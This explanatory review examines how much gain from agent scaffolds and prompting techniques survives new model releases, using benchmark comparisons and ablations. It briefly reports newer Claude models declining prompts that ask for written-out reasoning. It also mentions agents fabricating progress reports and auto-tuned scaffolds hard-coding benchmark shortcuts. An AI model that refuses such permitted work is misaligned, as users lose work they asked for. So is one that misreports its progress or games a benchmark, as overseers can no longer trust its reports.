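# How long gains from AI scaffolds and prompting techniques last when new models arrive

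## What a scaffold gain is and when it counts as obsolete

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Training sets its billions of internal numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed once the developer releases the model. Much of what an AI product does then depends on the ordinary software and text that engineers place around the model, called a scaffold or sometimes a harness. A good scaffold can raise a model's test score by tens of percentage points without changing the weights. When a stronger model arrives, the same scaffold may raise its score by as much, by less, or not at all, and sometimes it makes the new model perform worse. This matters to people who build on the models, because they may be maintaining code that no longer helps, and to people who forecast AI progress, because a gain that disappears with the next model cannot add to that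 model's own improvement.

### The model, its tools and the agent loop

A prompt is the text given to a model. It can include a question, instructions, examples, whole documents or a record of what has happened so far. The model only produces text, so it needs tools to open a file or search the web. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and puts the result in the next prompt. A model that works through a task by repeating these steps is called an agent.

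*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop that most agents still follow. In each turn the model writes a thought and then an action, and the software returns an observation. In the paper's Wikipedia experiments, Google's PaLM-540B could take three actions: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

One demonstration in the prompt starts with a question about how high the land is in the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The first turn consists of a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is to search for the Colorado orogeny and find where its eastern sector reaches, the action is a search for that page, and the observation is the start of the article, which does not mention the eastern sector. In the second turn, the thought is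 that this information is missing, and the action is to look up "eastern sector" on the same page, which turns up the High Plains. The demonstration ends three turns later with the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the share of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified has been a widely used benchmark for programming. It contains 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability, according to SWE-bench, the project that maintains it. Each task gives the agent a real code repository and a description of a reported bug. The agent edits the code, and the task counts as solved if hidden tests then pass.

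### What a scaffold contains

Lists of scaffold parts differ in their headings more than in their contents. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems, name six functions: observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study how scaffolds affect performance, and Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, a practitioner's guide, go down to the level of parts. Between them they cover:

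- the system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions at the head of every call, along with rule files and guides for particular kinds of task
- tools and their descriptions, and the sandbox (an isolated computer) in which they run
- rules for what stays in the prompt when a task outgrows the model's limit, such as summarising older steps
- memory files that carry notes from one session to the next
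- the loop itself, with its step limits and its hand-offs to other model calls that have narrower jobs
- checks, such as scripts that run the tests after every edit or block a destructive command, and steps in which the model criticises its own work
- search over candidate answers, where the software samples several attempts and picks one by majority vote or some other rule

Scaffolds vary widely in how much of this they include. A minimal scaffold is a single loop with little more than a shell and file access. One example is mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python around a single tool, the command shell. OpenHands, a much larger system, adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python environment. Agentless has no open-ended loop. It takes every task through the same fixed stages (locate the fault, write a repair, validate it), so the model never chooses what to do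 next.

### The gain formula and its four outcomes

A scaffold gain is the difference between two scores of the same model:

G(H, M) = S(M, H) − S(M, H0)

M is the model, H is the scaffold under study, S is the score on some benchmark, and H0 is a baseline scaffold. Anyone who reports a gain has to state the baseline, which can be a bare prompt or, more often now, a minimal scaffold.

In the ReAct experiments, the loop raised PaLM-540B's score on FEVER, a benchmark of factual claims to check, from 57.1% with a standard prompt to 60.9%, a gain of 3.8 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, it lowered the same model's score from 28.7% to 27.4%, a gain of −1.3 points. The same scaffold can therefore help a model on one benchmark and hurt it on another, so a claim that a scaffold "adds four points" means little unless the benchmark is named.

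Obsolescence concerns what happens to G when the model changes. Take an older model M1 and a newer model M2, keep H, H0 and the benchmark the same, and compare G(H, M1) with G(H, M2). The gain is obsolete if it has shrunk to zero or below on the newer model. Many gains shrink only part of the way, and the ratio G(H, M2) / G(H, M1), the carry-over, expresses how much remains. A gain of 10 points that becomes 4 points has a carry-over of 0.4. (The ratio is useful only where the older gain was clearly above zero.)

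Suppose, then, that a scaffold helped the older model. On the newer one its gain may simply persist, with a carry-over near 1.

A scaffold gain may also grow when a new model arrives. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running the experiment that weaker models would benefit more from scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Instead, most of the other models gained less than Anthropic's Opus did. The experiment compared models of different strength, not successive generations, but it is enough to show that nobody can assume the gain will shrink with a new model.

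A scaffold is clearly obsolete when its gain falls to zero. Osmani describes an example but gives no scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it neared its own estimate of the prompt limit, and Osmani wrote scaffolding to counteract this. Claude Opus 4.6 largely lacks this tendency, so the scaffolding is no longer needed.

Finally, the gain may turn negative. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent evaluation company, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. With mini-SWE-agent as H0, Codex has a gain of −6.2 points on that model.

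A scaffold's gain can shrink even as scores rise. A newer model may score higher both with and without the scaffold, but the gain shrinks if the score without it rises more. A scaffold with zero gain may still use time and tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill.

### What can distort the measurement

Nearly any scaffold looks good against a weak enough baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models under several scaffolds. Their baseline was the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, and they warn that their results depend on that choice. Many of the same scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

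Measuring a scaffold against its best rival can also create a false appearance of obsolescence, because the result depends on how well the rivals perform. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds on 18 tasks with four small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. The paper's own scaffold, Mingbird, beat its best rival by 0.46 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the smallest model and by only 0.07 with the largest. But the best rival changed along the way. A simple four-tool scaffold called pi scored 0.17 with the smallest model and 0.89 with the largest, where it was the strongest competitor. The gap between the best and worst of the five scaffolds showed no decline.

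The same experiment also contains the opposite error, a baseline stuck near the floor. One of the five scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, requires replies in a strict format that the small models mostly failed to produce, and 50 of its 72 runs left none of the required files. Such a low baseline makes the spread between scaffolds appear to widen as models improve, because only the higher scores can move. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also came from a different developer than the other three, which was enough to create a spurious peak in the middle of the curve. Wang and Huang conclude that a claim about how gains change with model size needs baselines above the floor, tasks that leave the largest model room to improve, and either a single model family throughout or two families at every size.

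The failure of mini-SWE-agent on small models shows that a minimal scaffold is not a neutral baseline, because it requires a model that can use a shell. If a newer model is just better at using the shell, S(M, H0) rises and every other scaffold's gain falls, regardless of what those scaffolds do.

Scaffold gains are also hard to measure near the top of the scale. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores have saturated. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, so no scaffold could add more than 3 points to that score. The usual correction is to compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p, instead of percentages. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 93%, at 0.41. Gundlach and colleagues use log-odds because they argue that a point gained near saturation often reflects a larger improvement in ability than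 a point gained mid-scale.

Log-odds can still mislead on a saturated benchmark, though. On 500 tasks, going from 97% to 98% means solving five more, which counts for about as much in log-odds as solving fifty more to go from 50% to 60%, so a little luck can look like a large gain. Another remedy is to exclude the tasks that both scaffolds solve. When Wang and Huang did this for their largest model, Mingbird's lead over a rival called goose rose from 0.26 to 0.44.

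Unequal budgets are harder to correct for afterwards. The GPT-5.5 run with mini-SWE-agent cost $1.36 and took about seven minutes per task, while the Codex run cost $0.65 and took under two. The 6.2-point deficit therefore reflects both the scaffold's design and the amount of work the model did. Budget probably doesn't explain all of it, since a run in a third scaffold, Factory, cost $1.13, took nearly as long as the mini-SWE-agent run and scored 76.2%. More often, the elaborate scaffold gets the larger budget. In the logs that Guo and colleagues examined from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the Meta-Harness scaffold and 62.9% in Terminus 2, but the median Meta-Harness run fed the model more than nine times as much text.

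*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the baseline the same budget as the scaffold. If the scaffold makes ten model calls per task, the baseline also gets ten runs, and its answers are combined, for instance by majority vote. Only the improvement over that combined result counts as a gain from the scaffold's design.

They also studied overfitting to a single benchmark in scaffolds that an AI system rewrites automatically to raise a score. They looked for benchmark-specific shortcuts, disabled them, and measured the drop. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, these shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average, and extra computation accounted for another 14%. The most extreme case was in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. There, the scaffold for a very small model grew into 503 lines of fixed rules that solved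 every task in the tuning set without ever calling the model. That scaffold would keep its perfect score on those tasks with any future model, so its gain would shrink exactly as fast as the baseline improved. Neither the score nor the gain would measure whether models still need help with household planning.

Rewriting code automatically presumably leads to this more often than writing it by hand does, so the 54% is not necessarily typical of all scaffolds. Still, Gundlach and colleagues raise the same concern about the specialist scaffolds in their data.

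### A worked example from SWE-bench Verified

Guo and colleagues collected published SWE-bench Verified scores for many pairings of model and scaffold, and their results for two models look like a clear case of obsolescence. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scores 23.2% with SWE-agent, an interactive agent with an interface designed for language models, and 38.8% with Agentless, a difference of 15.6 points, or 78 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.8% with the 100-line mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with the much more elaborate OpenHands, a difference of four tasks. The gap also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.74 to 0.05, so the newer model's closeness to the maximum score does not explain the change.

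The table sets these two entries beside others that use a more consistent pair of scaffolds.

| Model | Lower-scoring scaffold | Higher-scoring scaffold | Points | Log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent, 23.2% | Agentless, 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 33.6% | Agentless, 50.8% | 17.2 | 0.71 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 76.8% | OpenHands, 77.6% | 0.8 | 0.05 | Guo and colleagues |
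| Claude Opus 4.5, rerun | mini-SWE-agent, 77.8% | OpenHands, 79.0% | 1.2 | 0.07 | Qwen developers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 68.4% | OpenHands, 74.6% | 6.2 | 0.31 | Qwen developers |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | mini-SWE-agent, 71.1% | OpenHands, 71.3% | 0.2 | 0.01 | Qwen developers |

Other sources support the figures for Opus 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison reported the same 76.8% from the benchmark's official leaderboard, and Vals AI lists 76.4% for the same model and scaffold. The GPT-4o figure is less certain. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o with Agentless solves 33.2% of the tasks, so the survey's 38.8% probably comes from a later version of the scaffold. With OpenAI's number, the gap falls to 10 points, or 0.50 in log-odds, still about ten times the gap for Opus 4.5.

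The example is weak because it compares different scaffolds. The gain formula requires the same H and the same H0 for both models, but neither scaffold in the first pair appears in the second. The survey has no score for Agentless with Opus 4.5, or for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4o. The SWE-agent and Agentless pair does recur with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the gap is 0.71, practically unchanged. That comparison is also uncertain, because the SWE-agent run used the June 2024 release of the model, while the Agentless run may have used the stronger October release. A version of SWE-agent with better tools reached 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Agentless beats by only 1.8 points.

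The choice of upper scaffold matters as much. Guo and colleagues also list a score of 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in its developer's own closed scaffold. That is 4.1 points, or 0.25 in log-odds, above its score in mini-SWE-agent, a gain too large to treat as zero.

Run settings also differ. The 76.8% comes from a run with extended thinking, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it acts. At a medium reasoning setting, the same model and scaffold score 74.4%. That 2.4-point difference is three times the scaffold gain. For the GPT-5 family, the settings can change whether the richer scaffold appears to help or hurt. The survey lists OpenHands at 71.8% and mini-SWE-agent at 72.8%, an apparent loss for the richer scaffold, but the second figure comes from a GPT-5.2 run with extended thinking. GPT-5 at medium reasoning scores 65.0% with mini-SWE-agent.

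Chance could also explain the Opus result. With 500 tasks and a score near 77%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.9 points, more than twice the difference between the two scaffolds. Newer models' training data may also include some of these public bug fixes, a risk that the research group Epoch AI rates as high for this benchmark. That would raise the baseline score and shrink the gain without changing how much help the model needs on unfamiliar code.

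The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on an open model for programming, gives a better-matched comparison because the model's developers reran several competitors on the same three scaffolds with a limit of 300 turns. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands adds 6.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2 points for the stronger Opus 4.5. This is consistent with stronger models needing the richer scaffold less, but the two models belong to the same generation, so it does not show obsolescence over time.

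Two other results in the report complicate that reading. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores below Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, yet gains only 0.2 points from it. Its developers had trained it on many tool formats, so a small gain can reflect a model's training rather than its strength. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark that covers other programming languages, the same change of scaffold helps Opus, the stronger model, almost as much as Sonnet. It adds 3.4 points for Opus and 4.7 for Sonnet, or 0.17 and 0.20 in log-odds.

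Published scores suggest that elaborate scaffolds likely lost much of their advantage on SWE-bench Verified between 2024 and late 2025, but they don't show how much of the decline is due to changes in the models. To find out, researchers would need to run controlled ablations, removing one part of a fixed scaffold at a time and testing the older and newer models under the same settings.

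## Prompting techniques: step-by-step instructions, examples, personas and rules

Prompt text is the easiest part of a scaffold to ablate, because a researcher only has to delete a sentence. Few groups have run the same ablation on both an older and a newer model, but several have run similar comparisons, and the results vary a lot by technique.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A model generates each token based on all the text before it, so the steps it writes influence its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 with prompts that contained a few fully worked problems. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the drawback was that someone had to write a new prompt for every kind of task. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step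 by step", without any examples, improved results on many benchmarks, though often less than hand-written examples did. It raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

Step-by-step reasoning helped mostly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, models that answered at once were almost as accurate as models that reasoned first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The paper also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Much of the gain came from carrying it out, and a symbolic solver, a program that does the algebra exactly, did that part better. A tool could therefore already provide much of the gain on the models of the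 time.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts on five ordinary models and three reasoning models, which their developers had trained to reason at length before answering. Each model answered the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for only the answer, without explanation or thinking. Another included the instruction "Think step by step." The table gives the change in average accuracy from the first prompt to the second, for the models with published figures.

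| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | −3.3% |

The two Gemini Flash models come close to a controlled comparison because they belong to the same family. The gain fell from 13.5% on the older model to below zero on the newer one. On the reasoning models, the extra sentence also made each response take 20–80% longer, or roughly 10 to 20 seconds.

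Telling a model to reason step by step can also make it less consistent, which average scores don't show. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right in all 25 trials, the instruction raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 13.1%. Step-by-step reasoning helped with hard questions but sometimes introduced mistakes on easy ones.

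The large gains on ordinary models also depend on the baseline, an answer-only prompt that kept the models from writing out their reasoning. Without that restriction, many recent models wrote out some reasoning unprompted, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking those models for it had little effect. The instruction to reason step by step was therefore becoming less useful even on models without special reasoning training.

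The closest thing to a replication from 2026 is *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), which compares older and newer models within three families on 218 Python functions, using 19,620 generated solutions. Newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts than older ones did, or did worse with them. Newer Qwen models still gained substantially from examples and from a chain-of-thought variant called CCoT. Newer Mistral models kept their gain from CCoT, but gained less from plain chain-of-thought and from prompts that have the model reason in code. The paper attributes the GPT results to newer models having internalised the technique. That is plausible, but test scores alone can't confirm it, and the Qwen results show that prompts don't necessarily become obsolete when newer models are released.

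Developers now treat chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends it only when a model's built-in thinking is off, and users can't turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Those models may also decline prompts that ask them to write out their reasoning. On Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, such prompts can trigger a refusal that passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. An old chain-of-thought prompt can therefore leave its user with a weaker model than the one they chose because of Anthropic's policy, not the newer model's ability.

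OpenAI has moved the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that OpenAI still suggested explicit planning instructions for that model when developers switched reasoning off. Developers can no longer switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the option for some of the cheaper models in the family.

### Worked examples in the prompt

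Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. The model tends to copy their format and level of detail, and sometimes their method. In 2024 Anthropic called examples a "secret weapon", recommended three to five of them, and told developers that more examples meant better performance.

Medprompt, a Microsoft scaffold for medical exam questions, searched a pool of old questions for the ones most similar to each new question and put those in the prompt. GPT-4 had written the reasoning for every question in the pool, and Medprompt's developers removed the questions where that reasoning led to a wrong answer. The software then ran the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took a majority vote. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 78.9% when given only the question and 90.2%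 with Medprompt.

A year later, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 96.0% on MedQA when given only the bare question, without any examples (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024, *From Medprompt to o1*). The paper also tested the model on a Japanese licensing exam that became public after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised the exam. On that exam, o1-preview scored 98.2%, and GPT-4o scored 92.7% with a bare question, the same as the earlier GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

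These scores show that newer models overtook an older one with its scaffold, but not that the scaffold is obsolete. Nori and colleagues also tested parts of the scaffold one at a time on o1-preview. Five worked examples significantly lowered its MedQA score, and examples lowered scores on average across all the benchmarks. A more detailed task description helped a little. Majority voting over shuffled answer options still improved the score on every benchmark, though it requires several runs per question. So the gains from different parts of the scaffold did not last equally well, and the part that still helped consistently was the one that uses more computation.

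*From Harm to Help* (2025) tested smaller models that had learned from the written reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the researchers retrieved relevant problems and showed them with R1's own reasoning, in the same style as the training data. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond were still sizeably lower than with no examples. This makes it less likely that examples hurt reasoning models simply because they are the wrong kind.

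By July 2026 Anthropic's advice on tool use had reversed. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) warns that examples of how to use a tool confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and recommends putting the effort into the tool itself. For example, a model can work out most of how to use a to-do list tool from a status field that accepts only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed". Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that removing examples had helped because the model was more creative than the examples.

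Anthropic is not consistent about this, though. Its general guide for current models, *Prompting best practices*, still ranks examples among the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and recommends worked problems even for models that think before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* more narrowly recommends keeping an example if it encodes a product requirement or corrects a measured gap. Neither company scores examples of format separately from examples of method, so the evidence against examples is strongest for exam questions and thin for everything else.

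### Personas

A persona prompt assigns the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist." It changes the vocabulary and tone of the response, and many users have also expected it to improve accuracy.

Researchers at Wharton, several of whom also worked on the chain-of-thought report, tested whether personas improve accuracy. They gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similar ones from another. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that expert personas gave no consistent gain, and that matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Less knowledgeable personas often lowered accuracy, and a "toddler" persona did so in four of the six models. Some models given an expert role in the wrong subject declined to answer for lack of expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

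Lennart Meincke, a co-author, says personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. However, the study doesn't show a decline, because it includes no older models for comparison. Accuracy gains from personas may have been small or absent all along. Meincke still finds personas immensely useful for their effect on tone. The prompt template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still opens with a role of one or two sentences, which describes the model's job rather than praising its expertise.

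### Rules in system prompts

Developers usually add a rule to a system prompt because a model did something wrong. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to "default to writing no comments" in code and never to write multi-line comment blocks. Anthropic accepted that this rule would be wrong for users who wanted fuller documentation, because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt says "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and asks the model to match that code's comment density, naming and idiom.

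That replacement was part of a larger cut, in which Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One reason was that some instructions conflicted. In transcripts of their own sessions, the engineers found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason through the contradiction to do so.

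Part of the 80% cut removed no guidance. Some of the text was repetition, such as tool instructions that appeared in both the system prompt and the tool's own description. Detailed guidance on verification and code review moved into skills, which are instruction files that the agent opens when it needs them for a task. Anthropic has not published how much it deleted and how much it moved, or any scores for older models with the short prompt. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that older models still get the long prompt, so the team evidently believes that the extra text still helps them.

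A finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations can detect. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the same system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 was verbose. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained about quality, partly because of two unrelated faults, the engineers deleted lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company withdrew the line four days after its release. Similar testing could presumably also miss the harm from removing a useful line, although Anthropic says it has since tightened its testing of prompt changes.

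OpenAI found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66% in a sample of its internal coding tests. It calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. Its earlier guide for GPT-5.5 explains why old prompts might do harm. They spell out every step because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but with a newer model the same steps add noise and rule out better approaches. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a similar pattern called the "Prompting Inversion". In tests of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GSM8K, the value of a complex, constraining prompt depended on how capable the model was.

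New models also bring new faults, and developers write new rules to correct them. Individual rules may be short-lived, but every model so far has needed some. GPT-6 Astra stops to ask questions where earlier models would have made an assumption, so OpenAI supplies paragraphs that tell it to carry on. It also follows instructions more closely, which makes a forgotten line in an old skill file more disruptive. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests an instruction to check every progress claim against a tool result. In the company's tests, this simple rule nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

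### Instructions that only name a method

In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu published a test of common advice for coding agents. He had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the Zstandard compression format in Rust. He tested the agent under 26 prompt conditions, most of which named a testing or verification technique, and with four skills. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort settings and counted a run as a success only if the program passed every hidden test.

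Agents given no testing instructions scored well above average. Adding "Make no mistakes" made no difference that Luu could detect. Agents told to use test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code it checks, wrote twice as many tests but scored below average. Many of the extra tests avoided the hard cases. For example, one feature of the format splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, which would pass even if the program mixed them up. *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of a smaller Qwen model in which step-by-step testing instructions also did harm, raising the rate at which the agent broke working code above its baseline of about 6%.

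In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (2026), the programmer Zmiev argues that each new model makes existing workflows useless and cites Luu's results as support. Luu gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the agents did a poor job of testing in every condition and that naming a technique did not get them to use it properly. Agents with theorem provers, for example, mostly proved things that had never caused bugs. The instructions failed because they assumed a skill the model lacked, so their failure isn't evidence that the model had outgrown them. The experiment also covered only one model, so it can't show a change over time.

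A skill of five short points, which Luu had written in a couple of minutes based on mistakes he had seen agents make, scored highest. In it, he told agents to look for likely misreadings of the specification and to choose test cases in which a wrong reading would give a different result. He warns against trusting the exact ranking, and the agents almost never did the independent checks in a fresh context that the skill called for. Still, the result suggests that method instructions can help a current model if they target a real weakness. A popular but much longer skill for the Hegel testing library raised costs by 26% at one effort setting and 41% at the other, with no gain in correctness.

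Such targeted advice may not last long. Luu found that several habits that worked fairly reliably with GPT-5.5 stopped working or became less reliable with GPT-5.6, although the newer model seemed more capable overall.

### Teaching a method and supplying information

Some instructions teach the model a method, such as "think step by step" or "write the tests first". Others supply information the model does not have, such as a fact about a project ("we keep all our type definitions in one file") or a preference ("our customers dislike exclamation marks"). We should expect only the method instructions to stop helping as models improve.

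A good way to check a calculation or find a bug is much the same for every user, so developers can train it into the model. An instruction to use that method then no longer helps. If the instruction describes a worse method than the one the model would otherwise use, it makes the results worse.

Training cannot supply information about one user or project that the developer never had. Users' preferences also conflict. Suppose half of all teams want comments in their code and half want none, and nothing in their existing code reveals which. Without an instruction, no model can satisfy more than half of them on average. If an older model follows a stated preference 80% of the time, the instruction raises the success rate by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. If a newer model follows it 95% of the time, the gain grows to 45 points.

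The developers' current advice mostly follows this division. Anthropic tells users to keep the project notes that Claude Code reads short and to devote most of them to the peculiarities of the codebase. It recommends that skills contain opinions and knowledge specific to a team or product. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-5.6 can often work out the steps itself, but that they should still provide domain context, hard constraints and success criteria. Both companies also advise users to state which actions need approval. A stronger model can't infer any better than a weaker one whether its user has agreed to a purchase.

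Some information does become unnecessary in a prompt because the model can find it without help. Anthropic advises against writing down what Claude can see by looking at the files, and models can find more this way as they get better at searching. The old comment rule imposed one preference on everybody. Its replacement tells the model to check the surrounding code for the team's preference, and it is less detailed because that information was already in the repository.

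Many real instructions mix general method with information. "Run the tests before you finish" is general method, but the command that runs them in an unusual project is information, as is the fact that one of the tests always fails on Tuesdays. A rough way to sort them is to imagine a brilliant new employee, a comparison Anthropic also uses. Anything the employee would do unprompted is a candidate for deletion when the next model arrives, while the details they would have to ask a colleague about should stay in the prompt.

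## Agent workflows that stronger models no longer need

Many scaffolds use code to enforce steps, such as planning and checking, that a prompt can only request. An outer program controls when the model drafts, when it debugs, which earlier attempt it builds on and when it hands work to other model calls. If the program manages these steps because the model can't do so reliably alone, it is a substitute scaffold, and its gain should shrink as models learn to manage them.

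Some of the most elaborate substitute scaffolds are for machine-learning engineering, where an agent must write and run code that trains a predictor on a given dataset. A single attempt can take hours, and there are many possible approaches, so the agent's choice of what to try next matters a lot.

### How tree search and agent teams work

Early scaffolds for this work called the model through a chat interface, without tools. They pasted a summary of the data into the prompt and ran the script the model returned. If the script crashed, they sent the model the error message and prompted it for a corrected version.

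Tree search adds a way to choose which script to work on next. MLEvolve is one of several published scaffolds that Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. It works roughly like this:

1. The model drafts complete training scripts, which become the first branches of a tree.
2. The software runs each script and records its validation score, which measures the predictor on data held back from training.
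3. A selection rule picks an earlier script to continue from.
4. The model receives that script and an instruction to improve it, debug it or combine it with the best scripts from other branches. The result joins the tree as a new script.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, favouring the best scripts more heavily in the second half, and submits the one with the best validation score.

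The selection rule has to balance refining the best script against trying neglected ones. In their own experiments, Brilliantov and colleagues used a standard rule called UCB1, which gives every script n a value and continues from the highest:

R(n) = r / (N − 1) + 0.75 × √( ln(N + 1) / (k + 1) )

N is the number of scripts, k is the number of scripts derived directly from n, and r is the rank of the best score in n's branch, counting up from 0 for the worst. In a tree of ten scripts, the best one, which the model has revised five times (k = 5), gets 1 + 0.47 = 1.47. A middling script with r = 5 and no revisions (k = 0) gets 0.56 + 1.16 = 1.72, so the search picks the middling script next.

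Agent teams divide the work between model calls with different instructions. In Arbor, another published scaffold, a coordinator keeps a tree of ideas and their results, and executors test the chosen ideas in separate copies of the code. Other teams deliberate before each action. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, originally developed a scaffold called Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated one.

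### The machine-learning engineering ablation

Brilliantov and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, and Apple rebuilt a simple version of each kind of machinery in one codebase so that they could change one thing at a time. Their main benchmark was MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to train the best predictor. They used up to 30 of them. Every run had the same hardware, with one A100 graphics processor, and most used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. They measured how often a submission would have won a medal and its percentile, the percentage of human entries it beat.

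Giving the model a shell had by far the largest effect. In the chat version, the model wrote a script from a description of the data, and the software returned any errors until the script worked. In the shell version, the model could explore the files, run code and debug it in one session. Both had a limit of six hours. The shell dramatically improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another strong open-weight model, and it also helped the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. (The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from it than their preview versions did.)

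Once agents had a shell, the choice of search strategy made little difference. The researchers chained short shell sessions for 24 hours under four rules: always continue from the latest script, always continue from the best one, use UCB1, or start afresh each time. UCB1 had the largest lead over starting afresh, at 2.71 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.44 to 6.60). No two strategies differed significantly in percentile or medal rate.

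They then removed the search program. The resulting scaffold, Malena, runs a single session for the full 24 hours and prompts the model to continue whenever it stops early. Malena won medals more often than each of the four search strategies, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points, and all four differences were significant. Its lead in percentile over UCB1 and over always continuing from the best script was not significant.

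| Method | Percentile of the submission chosen | Percentile of the best submission made |
|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 |
| Continue from the best | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| Continue from the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 |
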